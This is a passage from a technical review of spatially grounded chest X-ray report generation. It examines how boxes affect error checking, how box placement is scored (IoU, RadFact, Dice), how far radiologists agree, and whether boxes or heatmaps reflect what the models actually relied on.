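Across the collection that the 20 reports came from, however, Bannur and colleagues' automatic scores for the same model imply that the radiologists' reports supported only about half of the sentences with boxes, compared with over 70% of all sentences. If so, mistakes are concentrated in the sentences that a reader can check with a box. But the scoring marked a sentence as unsupported even if only part of it was wrong, and the radiologist accepted 91% of sentences unchanged.

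The mix of error types also depends on the model. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) counted 44,888 errors that six AI models made on chest X-rays. None of the models was a specialised report generator. False findings made up 50% of the errors, omissions 30% and wrong locations only 3%. Some prompts asked for possible diagnoses, which invites speculation, so a system built to draft reports would probably produce a different mix.

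### A simple model

The overall effect of boxes depends on what they do to the checking of the whole report. Let *F* be the number of false findings in a set of drafts and *M* the number of omissions. Let *d* be the share of false findings that readers catch, and *o* the share of omissions. The number of errors left after checking is

*U* = *F*(1 − *d*) + *M*(1 − *o*)

Suppose there are 20 errors of each kind. All the numbers here are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

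| Situation | *d* | *o* | False findings left | Omissions left | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Boxes help readers catch false findings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Boxes also draw attention away from the rest of the image | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4 | 14 | 18 |

In the second row, boxes help readers catch four more false findings. In the third, readers also miss four more omissions, which cancels the benefit. Boxes reduce the total number of errors only if *F* times the rise in *d* is greater than *M* times the fall in *o*. With 10 false findings and 30 omissions, the same rise in *d* would prevent only two errors, and a fall in *o* of less than 0.07 would cancel that gain. With 30 false findings and 10 omissions, it would prevent six, and boxes would still reduce the total even if readers missed every omission. Experiments on missed findings can test whether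 boxes change *o*, which they could also raise by saving readers time.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but they aren't. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists reviewed reports with deliberately inserted errors. The researchers intended every error to be significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the false findings as clinically insignificant. In the review of MAIRA-2, the only two errors with significant implications for the patient were omissions: an abnormal patch in the lung, and broken ribs that explained the patient's chest pain.

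Suppose only six of the 20 false findings matter but all 20 omissions do. Raising *d* from 0.6 to 0.8 now catches an average of 1.2 more important errors, and a fall in *o* from 0.5 to 0.44 is enough to cancel that gain.

The formula also leaves out correct sentences that readers wrongly delete. Fok and Weld describe answers that are "right for the wrong reason", where a bad explanation may lead someone to reject good advice. A misplaced box beside a true finding could have that effect. If one sentence in 38 is faulty, roughly the rate for MAIRA-X, 20 faulty sentences come with about 740 correct ones. Wrongly deleting 1% of the correct sentences would create about seven new errors, more than the four errors that boxes prevented in the example.

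### Could a box make a false sentence more convincing?

The main objection to this argument is that a box may make readers believe a sentence without helping them check it. Tanida and colleagues present greater trust as an advantage, but trust is useful only if readers place it in the correct sentences. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people trusted an AI more simply because it gave an explanation, and in one of them the explanation's quality made no difference.

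A believable box is also easy to produce. As a baseline, Seibold and colleagues guessed a region for each finding that radiologists had marked on X-rays, based on the usual location for that type of finding and without using the image. The centre of the radiologist's box fell inside the guessed region for 94% of findings in one dataset and 65% in another. A sensibly placed box, like the one for the invented pneumothorax, is therefore weak evidence that the model detected anything, but a reader could easily mistake it for strong evidence.

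Research on written justifications gives this worry some support. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged whether AI answers to maths problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the reasoning helped. When AI models were the judges, rewording a justification didn't make errors easier to detect, but adding relevant outside information did.

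The radiologist already has the image, so a box adds only a suggestion of where to look. Its value depends on whether the radiologist would otherwise have missed or skipped that spot. This limits how far the last result can be read in favour of boxes, even though the image, unlike the model's own reasoning, is outside information.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a way to measure the effect. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because a clinician who accepted every sentence from MAIRA-X without checking would be right about 97% of the time. Their measure gives equal weight to four groups of answers, divided by whether the answer is correct and whether people judge it correctly without the justification.

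The most informative results for boxes would be how many false sentences readers accept without a box but reject once they have one, and how many they reject without a box but then accept. The argument that boxes help readers check sentences would hold up if boxes led them to reject more false sentences overall without also rejecting more true ones. The boxes for the false sentences would need to come from a real report generator, because boxes that researchers had put in absurd places would make the errors too easy to spot. Experiments on wrong AI advice come close to this test.

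## How often is the box in the right place?

When the sentence is correct, specialised chest X-ray systems put the box in roughly the right place about 70 to 80% of the time. The figure depends heavily on what counts as the right place, and radiologists often draw different boxes for the same finding. General-purpose AI models do much worse.

### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually score a model's box by its IoU (shared area divided by total area covered) with a reference box that a radiologist drew.

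If the reference box is 100 by 100 pixels and the model's box is the same size but 50 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33. If both boxes are instead 20 by 20 and the shift is 10 pixels, they share 200 pixels and together cover 600, so the IoU is still 0.33.

Many studies count a box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the reference box is at least 0.5. If the two boxes are the same size, that allows a sideways shift of a third of their width, which is 33 pixels for a box 100 pixels wide but less than seven for one 20 pixels wide. A 10-pixel miss therefore passes for the large box, with an IoU of 0.82, and fails for the small one, with 0.33. A model that misses by the same number of pixels on every finding will score worse on nodules than on enlarged hearts.

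A clinician may not need that much precision, since a reader who looks 10 pixels away from a nodule will probably still see it. A box that is somewhat too big may also be good enough. Qiu (2026) points out in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* that a box with five times the area of the reference can't score above 0.2, however well centred it is. A box twice as wide and twice as tall as a nodule scores 0.25 at best, but still shows the reader where the nodule is. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by 60% of its width also scores 0.25, but leaves out most of the nodule.

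For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also scored MedGrounder with a looser measure, which counts a box as correct if its centre falls inside the reference region. A box with badly drawn edges can still pass, but so can one that is too large to be useful, because the measure doesn't account for size.

### How far radiologists agree

Much of the testing uses *PadChest-GR*, which contains 4,555 chest X-ray studies from one Spanish hospital, 3,099 of them abnormal. The reports include 7,037 sentences describing positive findings and 3,422 describing negative ones (something absent or normal). Two radiologists from a team of 14 independently reviewed each positive finding, so each positive sentence has up to two sets of boxes. About 12% of positive sentences have no boxes, often because the finding was diffuse or affected the whole chest.

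When both radiologists drew boxes, the researchers chose one set as the reference. If one set lay mostly inside the other, they chose the inner set, assuming it was more precise. Otherwise, they chose a senior radiologist's set over a junior's. They then applied some further rules and chose at random for the last 7%.

The second radiologist's boxes cover 5,242 findings, and their median IoU with the official boxes is 0.53. At the 0.5 threshold used to score models, the second radiologist would have failed on nearly half of these findings. Roughly 970 other findings have only one set of boxes, presumably because the other radiologist drew nothing. The radiologists couldn't adjust the brightness or contrast of the images, so they may have agreed less than they would at work.

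In *CheXTemporal*, Prakash, Gao and colleagues (2026) had radiologists box a named finding without seeing the report. Agreement was lower still, with a mean IoU of about 0.43. In *CheXthought* (2026), the regions that pairs of annotators marked on the same X-ray had a mean IoU of 0.60.

Even published reference boxes may be inaccurate. For *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), two raters checked 120 boxes that radiologists had drawn for MS-CXR, a widely used set of report phrases with boxes. One rater judged 48% of them accurate and the other 39%, and they agreed on only 33%. A model that matched those boxes perfectly would therefore reproduce many that another reader would reject.

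Part of the disagreement is probably about edges rather than location. In *Segmentation of Pulmonary Opacification in Chest CT Scans of COVID-19 Patients* (2020), 12 experts outlined cloudy areas of lung on the same 43 CT slices. The experts generally focused on the same regions, but their outlines overlapped poorly. The researchers attributed this to the overlap measure, IoU, which assumes hard borders that these areas don't have.

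An average IoU between 0.5 and 0.6 may therefore be about as good as another radiologist's. A higher score can mean that the model has learned how one dataset's annotators draw boxes, which varies between datasets. When Zhang and colleagues added PadChest-GR to the training data, MedGrounder's success rate on pleural effusions in MS-CXR fell from 50% to 14%. The test included few effusions, but effusion boxes do tend to be placed differently in the two datasets.

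### Scoring the text and the box together

IoU says nothing about whether the sentence is true. Bannur and colleagues built a set of measures called RadFact to score MAIRA-2's text and boxes together. It works in three steps:

1. A language model takes each generated sentence and decides whether the radiologist's report supports it, naming the sentences that provide the support.
2. If a supported sentence has boxes, software compares them with the boxes on those supporting sentences. The generated boxes pass if at least half of their pixels lie inside the radiologist's.
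3. The whole process then runs in reverse, checking each of the radiologist's sentences and boxes against the generated report.

The first direction gives precision, which drops when the AI report includes false findings, and the reverse gives recall, which drops when it omits findings. Each has three versions. The "logical" version scores only the text, the "grounding" version scores the boxes on supported sentences, and the "spatial" version requires both the text and the box to be right.

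The invented draft scores differently on these measures. Two of its three findings, the consolidation and the normal heart, are correct, so its logical precision is two out of three. If the consolidation box is well placed, its grounding precision is 100%, because that measure excludes the false pneumothorax. Its spatial precision is only 50%, because one of its two boxes marks the false pneumothorax. The missing nodule lowers logical and spatial recall.

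Bannur and colleagues tested MAIRA-2 on PadChest-GR and on a private collection of reports from US hospitals:

| RadFact score | US hospitals, precision | US hospitals, recall | PadChest-GR, precision | PadChest-GR, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical (text) | 74.1% | 72.8% | 56.0% | 51.4% |
| Grounding (box, if the text is right) | 68.8% | 90.6% | 80.2% | 76.6% |
| Spatial (text and box) | 33.5% | 34.2% | 37.1% | 23.8% |

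These scores imply that out of 100 sentences with boxes in the US reports, about 34 had correct text and a well-placed box, and another 15 had correct text but a badly placed box. The rest were the unsupported half mentioned earlier, so wrong or partly wrong text was a much bigger problem than misplaced boxes. The language model that judges the sentences also makes mistakes, and was right 92% of the time in a separate check.

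The overlap rule is fairly lenient. The 100-pixel box that was 50 pixels off, with an IoU of 0.33, would just pass. A tiny box anywhere inside the reference would also pass, although it would fail the reverse check. On the US reports, MAIRA-2's boxes usually covered the radiologists' boxes but often extended well beyond them, so grounding recall is much higher than precision. The boxes were probably this large because a large share of the model's training reports came from the earlier annotation round, which had bigger boxes.

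Grounding precision can also rise while a report gets worse. When Bannur and colleagues trained an earlier version of MAIRA-2 only on reports with boxes, its text got worse, but grounding precision rose from 68.2% to 74.3%. The model wrote fewer supported sentences and boxed a larger share of them correctly. *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026) instead proposes a single score, which multiplies the overlap of two boxes by the similarity of their text. A single score is easier to compare, but a low one could mean that either the text or the box was wrong.

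### Placing boxes for correct sentences

Zhang and colleagues took the text errors out by giving the models sentences from radiologists' own reports. Their strictest measure requires exactly the right number of boxes, each with an IoU of at least 0.5. These are the results on PadChest-GR:

| Measure | MedGrounder | MAIRA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, sentences with one box | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| Fully correct, sentences with several boxes | 24.5% | 14.9% |
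| Fully correct, all sentences | 62.2% | 60.7% |
| Centre-of-box score (F1), all sentences | 79.6 | 75.1 |

The figures for all sentences overstate how well the models place boxes, because 41% of the sentences needed no box and both models drew none for most of those. On sentences with one box, each model got slightly under half fully right. For comparison, the second radiologist in PadChest-GR would have passed a similar overlap test only a little more than half the time.

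Scores varied widely by finding. On MS-CXR, MedGrounder's boxes were fully correct for every enlarged heart, 39% of pneumothoraces and 17% of lung opacities (a general term for white patches). The centre-of-box scores were 100, 75 and 73 respectively, so for the two harder findings the model often located the right area but didn't match its edges.

The perfect score for hearts is less impressive because the heart is always in much the same place. Qiu tested this by moving boxes that software had derived from heatmaps to positions chosen without regard to the finding, keeping each box's size the same. On a loose overlap measure, the moved boxes counted as correct for every enlarged heart. Radiologists' boxes beat the moved ones on between four and seven findings, depending on the radiologist, so the control can be beaten.

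When an AI system writes the sentences, the quality of the text matters more than the choice of box model. On all 915 PadChest-GR test reports, MAIRA-2's text had a spatial score (precision and recall combined) of 27.9 with its own boxes and 28.2 with MedGrounder's. On a subset of 38 reports, MedGrounder's grounding scores were similar for text from CXRMate-RRG24 (97.1) and MAIRA-2 (95.5), but its spatial score was higher with MAIRA-2's text (53.5 versus 41.6) because MAIRA-2's sentences were more often true.

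### General-purpose models

Hospitals might also want to ask a general-purpose model where a finding is. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, tested how well such models locate things in medical images, and whether locating them helps the models answer questions about the images (visual question answering, or VQA). They used 418 requests, such as "Locate the liver", built from SLAKE, a public radiology dataset. Most of the targets were organs rather than the findings a report would describe.

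The table gives each model's mean IoU overall and for the smallest and largest quarters of targets. A side swap is a box placed in the wrong half of the image. Chen and colleagues counted side swaps on 56 requests that named a side.

| Model | Mean IoU | IoU of 0.5 or more | Smallest targets | Largest targets | Side swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.24 | 17.9% | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.20 | 18.2% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 32% |
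| GPT-5.1 | 0.16 | 6.9% | 0.03 | 0.31 | 75% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 0.13 | 4.3% | 0.03 | 0.23 | 73% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.11 | 3.6% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 5% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 0.07 | 2.6% | – | – | – |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 0.05 | 0.0% | – | – | – |
| Same box in the centre of every image | 0.10 | 2.6% | – | – | – |

Chen and colleagues describe all of these models as at or barely above the centre-box baseline. That slightly understates GPT-5.5's performance, since it scored more than twice the baseline and never picked the wrong side. But fewer than one in five of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5, and it nearly always failed on small targets, where a reader would need the most help. When asked to locate a small lesion, models often drew a box around the whole organ.

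The two medical models did worse than the baseline, so medical training alone doesn't teach a model to draw boxes. General training in finding objects isn't enough either, since Grounding DINO, a detector trained on everyday images, scored 0.08.

Chen and colleagues then cropped the image to a box and asked the model a question about what was left. When four of the models used their own boxes, three became less accurate on questions with yes-or-no or one-word answers. Bad boxes could explain that, so the researchers repeated the test with SLAKE's reference boxes on 589 questions about anatomy and abnormalities. Accuracy still fell for all four:

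| Model | Full image | Cropped to the correct box |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% |

The researchers think the crops removed anatomy that the models needed, such as clues to which side of the body the image showed. The models may also be unused to tightly cropped scans, which the experiment didn't test separately. Either way, the result is a reason not to hide the rest of the image. It doesn't count against drawing a box, because a clinician reading a grounded report still has the whole X-ray.

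Further training fixed much of the localisation problem. Chen and colleagues took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model with a mean IoU of 0.11, and trained three versions of it on the same questions and answers. The first version was trained on nothing else. Its accuracy on SLAKE's short-answer questions rose from 64.6% to 77.1%, but it stopped producing boxes altogether. When asked for one, it gave phrases like "Left Lung".

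The second version also trained on requests for boxes, but with the correct boxes shuffled among the requests. It produced a box every time, with a mean IoU of just 0.02. The third trained on the correct boxes, which made up about 15% of its training examples, and reached a mean IoU of 0.39, or 0.36 on images that weren't in its training data. Learning to draw boxes didn't lower its short-answer accuracy, which was 78.4%. However, its training data came from the same dataset as the test, so it had also learned that dataset's way of drawing boxes.

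Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3-Flash in July 2026, and neither is still its maker's newest model. The scores may also understate what some of the models could do, because Chen and colleagues read every model's answers in the same way. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a November benchmark of biology images, found that models write coordinates in different formats, such as pixels or a scale from 0 to 1,000. Reading one model's boxes in the wrong format would have lowered its mean IoU by 0.68.

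Once the format was sorted out, the best model in the biology benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached a mean IoU of 0.87, compared with 0.42 for drawing an average box on every image. Twelve of the 18 models still did worse than the average box. A general model can therefore localise well on some kinds of image, but this doesn't show that it could do so on X-rays. *GroundedSurg* (2026) measured a mean box IoU of only 0.14 for GPT-5.2 when it had to find the instruments in surgical images.

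### When a detection must also be in the right place

A detector can correctly call an X-ray abnormal while marking the wrong spot. *Localization-adjusted diagnostic performance and assistance effect of a computer-aided detection system* (Lee, Ha and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this mattered for a commercial Korean product that outlines consolidation and pneumothorax. The study tested the product on 1,050 chest X-rays and counted a detection only if the outline overlapped enough with the one radiologists had agreed on.

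The overlap measure here is the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It rises and falls with IoU but is higher for any partial overlap. The table shows the share of abnormal X-rays that the product detected as the required overlap increased.

| Minimum Dice | Equivalent IoU | Consolidation | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.3% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 89.7% | 95.6% |
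| 0.4 | 0.25 | 88.3% | 95.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 80.3% | 93.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 46.3% | 79.2% |

The same product could thus be said to detect 90% of consolidations or fewer than half. South Korea's regulator accepted a Dice score of 0.2 as the minimum for a clinically useful location, far below the IoU of 0.5 that researchers tend to require. At the regulator's threshold, the location requirement hardly changed the results.

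These were mostly large abnormalities, though, with a median area of over 60 square centimetres, and the researchers had excluded X-rays with catheters or surgical wires. The product was more likely to miss smaller abnormalities, so a small pneumothorax at the top of the lung would be a harder test.

In a separate trial, six clinicians read X-rays first without the product and later with it. Among the abnormalities they missed without the product, its outlines had an average Dice score of 0.60 where the clinicians corrected themselves on the second reading and 0.37 where they missed the abnormality again. Better outlines may have persuaded them, or some abnormalities may have been easier for both the software and the clinicians to find.

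### CT scans

Knowing where to look could save a reader more time on a CT scan than on an X-ray. ReXGroundingCT, a public dataset that links written findings to three-dimensional outlines, covers 3,142 chest CT scans with between 104 and 1,005 slices each. It contains 8,028 pairs of a finding and its outline.

Overlap scores tend to be lower in three dimensions because the errors in each dimension multiply. A well-centred box that is 1.5 times the correct length in each direction has an IoU of 0.44 on a flat image but 0.30 in a volume. Averages also depend on which boxes a study includes. *RadSight* (2026), which covers both flat images and volumes, averages IoU only over predicted boxes that already match a reference box well enough, so complete misses don't lower its mean as they do in Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

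CT studies often use a very low threshold instead. *Decouple and Reason* (2026), which tests a model on ReXGroundingCT, counts a finding as a hit if the Dice score is at least 0.1, equivalent to an IoU of about 0.05. By the same standard, a model in *Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT* (2026) scored a hit in 72.5% of cases on one test set and 77.3% on another.

A marked region can pass that test with 19 times the volume of the finding, provided it contains the whole finding. Such a region is only about 2.7 times as long as the finding in each direction, so for a one-centimetre nodule it would still narrow the search to less than three centimetres of the scan.

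## Does the box show what the model relied on?

A box shows readers where in the image to check a sentence. Readers may also assume that the model relied on that region when it wrote the sentence. If it did, the box is faithful, but this needs separate evidence. A good overlap score supports only the claim that the box marks the right place.

Suppose a model has learned that patients with a chest drain, a tube that lets air out of the chest, usually have a pneumothorax. It detects a drain, writes "right apical pneumothorax" and puts a box at the top of the right lung, where boxes for that phrase usually go. If the patient does have a pneumothorax, the box leads the reader to it. But the box is wrong as an explanation of the model's finding, because the model relied on the drain. A faithful box would have surrounded the drain and been less useful to someone looking for the edge of the lung.

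MAIRA-2 writes each sentence before the coordinates that go with it, so the box can't have caused the sentence. At best, both come from the same visual evidence. A model also doesn't need accurate boxes to answer well. The model that Chen and colleagues trained on shuffled boxes placed its boxes almost at random, yet it answered 79.7% of SLAKE's short-answer questions correctly, compared with 78.4% for the version trained on correct boxes.

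In *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's statement depended on an image region, rather than whether software can find a region that matches it. Testing for dependence requires changing the region and checking whether the statement changes too.

### Changing the image and keeping the question

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* reports an audit of this kind. The researchers asked AI systems with downloadable weights 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and then changed only the image. Five systems received the image and the question. Two language models received only the question, as controls. An eighth system, RAD-DINO, was a simple classifier that used only the image.

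In one test, the researchers replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The new X-ray had either the same label for the finding, so the correct answer stayed the same, or the opposite label, so the correct answer reversed. A model that bases its answer on the finding should change that answer only when the label changes.

In another test, the researchers used 452 questions based on the radiologists' boxes in MS-CXR. They blacked out either the boxed region of the original X-ray or a control region of the same size. The control region was either in a far corner of the image or in a matched position, usually the box's mirror image on the other side of the chest.

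The table shows the share of each system's originally correct answers that changed.

| System | Opposite-label X-ray | Same-label X-ray | Marked region hidden | Matched region hidden | Corner hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
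| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed. Its last three figures are based on only 25 answers. The other four systems used the image, but they kept roughly half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about X-rays from a second institution.

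Measuring accuracy alone would have missed much of this. On the 452 MS-CXR questions, where the finding is always present, a language model given no images scored 91.8%. On the questions both models answered, it scored 4.5 percentage points higher than Gemma-4-26B.

Blacking out the marked region changed 29.8% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, about three times as many as blacking out the matched control region, but most of its correct answers stayed the same. All four image-using systems depended more on the marked region than on the control regions, though for Qwen3-VL-32B the difference between the marked and matched regions was small.

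Some of those answers may still have come from the image. In 176 of the 452 cases, the finding had more than one box, and the others stayed visible. In the 276 cases with a single box, Gemma-4-26B's share rose to 37.6%, while Qwen3-VL-32B's fell to 13.3%. A disease can also leave signs outside its box, and radiologists judged many of the MS-CXR boxes inaccurate.

The share of correct answers that changed when the marked region was hidden varied widely by finding. Gemma-4-26B changed 48.0% of its correct answers about enlarged hearts but only 5.9% of those about pleural effusions. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 69.7% on pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), but this may have happened because a large piece of either lung was covered, rather than because the model relied on the marked region in particular. The radiologists who rated the boxes accepted almost none for edema, and hiding the matched region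 also changed between a third and 58% of the three multimodal models' correct edema answers.

A clinician can't take a model's high confidence as a sign that it used the evidence in the marked region. The four image-using systems were less confident, on average, in correct answers that changed when the region disappeared than in those that didn't. Average confidence was 97.9% versus 99.7% for Gemma-4-26B and 82.3% versus 93.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B. This may be because a model changes its answer more easily when it is less certain.

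### Radiologists in the same test

Two radiologists read 200 of the X-rays, half of which showed the finding in question. They were right 86.0% and 82.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% to 73.0% for the AI systems. The systems that used the images did worst on X-rays without the finding, wrongly answering "yes" for 40% to 49% of them.

The radiologists also read the 100 positive X-rays with regions hidden. Blacking out the marked region changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and only 13.3% of the other's. The three multimodal models that used the image fell in between, at 20.5% to 27.7%. An answer that survives the test is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the finding, since radiologists often reached the same answer from the rest of the image. (The researchers had told them to try.)

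On the 50 X-rays whose boxes one of the radiologists rated as accurate, hiding the region changed 62.2% and 24.4% of the two radiologists' correct answers, well above their rates on all 100. The models' rates ranged from 18.9% to 35.9%, so their reliance on the region rose less, if at all, when the box was accurate. Each radiologist's rate is based on only 45 answers.

All three radiologists in the study also read a separate set of 80 X-rays, chosen partly because many were hard for AI models. Every X-ray showed the finding asked about, so LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering "yes". The radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%.

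These results apply only indirectly to grounded reports. The models answered yes-or-no questions and drew no boxes, and the researchers hid regions that radiologists had marked, so the 29.8% does not estimate how often a box from MAIRA-2 is faithful. The researchers say that models may use images differently when writing reports, and that the same tests could work on a generated report. A tester would hide the area inside the system's own box, generate the report again and check whether the sentence linked to that box disappears, then repeat the test with a control region.

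### Does the text depend on the regions?

In a cruder test, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an entirely black image to systems that do write reports (*Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints*). The existing systems they tested still produced clinical descriptions, and some reported abnormalities. ChEX, which locates regions and describes them, produced 25 descriptions, more than its average of 20.6 on real X-rays.

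Yang and colleagues' own system, RadCarve, first selects sets of anatomical regions, then writes each passage from the image features of one set. It produced one description of the black image, compared with an average of 5.6 for real images, and that description mentioned none of the 14 standard observations. In a test on 86,011 passages, the model nearly always assigned a lower probability to the correct text when the researchers substituted other regions from the same X-ray.

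So a designer can make text depend on chosen regions, as RGRG also does by writing from one region at a time. RadCarve's regions are still standard parts of the chest, and part of its input comes from a network that has processed the whole image, so information from outside a region can affect the text. The text can also depend on the right region and still describe it incorrectly.

*S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used brain MRI scans to test whether a model's written reasoning follows its boxes. Doctors drew boxes on about 12,000 images, described what was inside, graded it and classified each image as showing no, mild or moderate dementia. The researchers trained a medical model, ExGra-Med, to produce the same four steps in order. Its final classification was right 60.4% of the time.

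They then gave the model some of the correct steps. Correct boxes alone raised accuracy by only about two points, but adding correct descriptions raised it to 99%. The descriptions nearly determined the classification, and the coordinates helped little when the model had to write the descriptions itself.

Accuracy was 62% when the correct boxes were written as coordinates and 73% when the same regions were highlighted on the image. Le-Duc and colleagues found that the model gave little attention to the coordinates and sometimes wrote descriptions that didn't match the marked regions. Written coordinates can therefore come directly before a description but have little influence on it.

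They also trained the model with each image's boxes replaced by boxes from other images, and with no boxes at all:

| Boxes in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct boxes | 60.4% |
| Boxes from other images | 55.4% |
| No boxes | 44.4% |

Le-Duc and colleagues take this as evidence that accurate boxes matter. Accuracy does seem to matter, but boxes from the wrong images recovered 11 of the 16 points that the model lost when it had no boxes. One possible reason is that dementia affects similar parts of the brain in different patients, so a box from another image may still be roughly right. The model may also benefit from the four-step format regardless of the coordinates. The test images came from only nine patients, so small differences are unreliable.

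### When a correct region changes a correct answer

*Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) ruled out bad localisation as an explanation by giving models the correct region. The study collected 2,494 multiple-choice questions about medical images, each with a reference mask, a shape that exactly covers the relevant region.

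The researchers gave a version of Qwen3.5-9B that they had trained further the correct mask for each chest X-ray. This changed 8.1% of its answers from wrong to right and 5.7% from right to wrong. The model corrected fewer errors when it instead chose between two of its own answers without a mask, so the mask did more than add random variation. But new errors offset most of the corrections, leaving a net gain of 2.4 percentage points.

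The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 the same masks drawn in different ways. The table shows how each one changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a coloured overlay on the region.

| Drawing style | Chest X-ray | Breast ultrasound | Bowel endoscopy | Kidney CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | +6.0 | +0.8 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Bounding box | +6.3 | −0.8 | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Arrow | −2.0 | −3.1 | −5.5 | −2.3 |
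| Measuring calipers | +14.7 | −0.8 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Crop | +9.7 | −4.7 | −7.5 | −6.0 |

If GPT-5.6 had used the mask only to find the right place, the marking style should have made little difference. The chest X-ray result is especially odd because those masks covered the whole lungs rather than the disease. Calipers across the lungs gave the model almost no information about where to look, yet accuracy was 14.7 points higher with calipers than with the overlay. Huang, Dong and colleagues suggest that each style emphasises something different, such as size or edge shape, and that marks can also prompt false associations.

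Since the region was an input here, the result matters most for systems such as ARIVE, which crop a region and then analyze it again. Even when the region is correct and the model has used it, the answer may depend on how the software presented the region to the model.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' marks

Researchers faced the same problem earlier with heatmaps. Saporta and colleagues (2022) introduced CheXlocalize, a benchmark that compares heatmaps from chest X-ray classifiers with radiologists' outlines. This tests whether a heatmap marks the disease, but it can't fully test whether the heatmap shows what the model relied on. A heatmap that highlights a chest drain instead of a pneumothorax may accurately show that the model relied on the drain.

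*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) keeps only the test cases where editing the expert-marked region showed that the region drove the model's answer. A heatmap that misses the region in one of these cases has therefore missed something the model used.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, measured which parts of an X-ray affected the model's answer. They divided the image into 256 patches, hid one at a time and recorded how far the model moved away from its original answer. They mapped these results and compared the map with the model's attention heatmap, which shows how much internal weight the model gave each part of the image.

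The two maps were almost unrelated. The correlation between their rankings of image patches, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, was −0.10 for the standard MedGemma-4B and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B, which used a coarser grid. LLaVA-Rad scored +0.14, but it barely used the image, giving the same answer without it 99.1% of the time. Five other ways of making heatmaps for MedGemma reached correlations of at most about 0.05.

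The heatmaps also overlapped poorly with radiologists' outlines on CheXlocalize, where no method placed more than 22% of a vision-language model's heatmap inside them. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the patch-hiding results, because the figure was only 21% for one of the ordinary classifiers used as a positive control.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays, by hiding the regions that radiologists had boxed. Its answers depended on those regions in a Vietnamese dataset, but not clearly in a Spanish one. Faithfulness can apparently vary between hospitals for the same model.

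Unlike a heatmap, a MAIRA-2 box is not derived from the model's internal workings, so if heatmaps fail as explanations, there is even less reason to treat the box as one. Its sharp edges also hide any uncertainty about what influenced the text. Sadanandan and Behzadan leave open whether models built to locate findings would pass their tests.

### Is it enough for the clinician to check the image?

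Arguably, a box doesn't need to show what the model relied on, because the clinician is checking the X-ray, not the model's reasoning. If the box leads a radiologist to a pneumothorax, the sentence reporting it is true however the model arrived at it. MedGrounder adds boxes to another system's report, so its boxes can't explain why that system wrote anything, but they can still save a reader time.

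The reply works for a single positive finding that the reader can recognise once they look, but it is weaker when the contents of the box are ambiguous. Doubtful cases are common, since the two radiologists in the image-use audit gave different answers on 19% of the unaltered X-rays. A radiologist in doubt may treat the AI's sentence as a second opinion, but it is one only if the model based the finding on the image. If MAIRA-2 took "pneumothorax" from the Indication, the radiologist would be counting the Indication twice as evidence.

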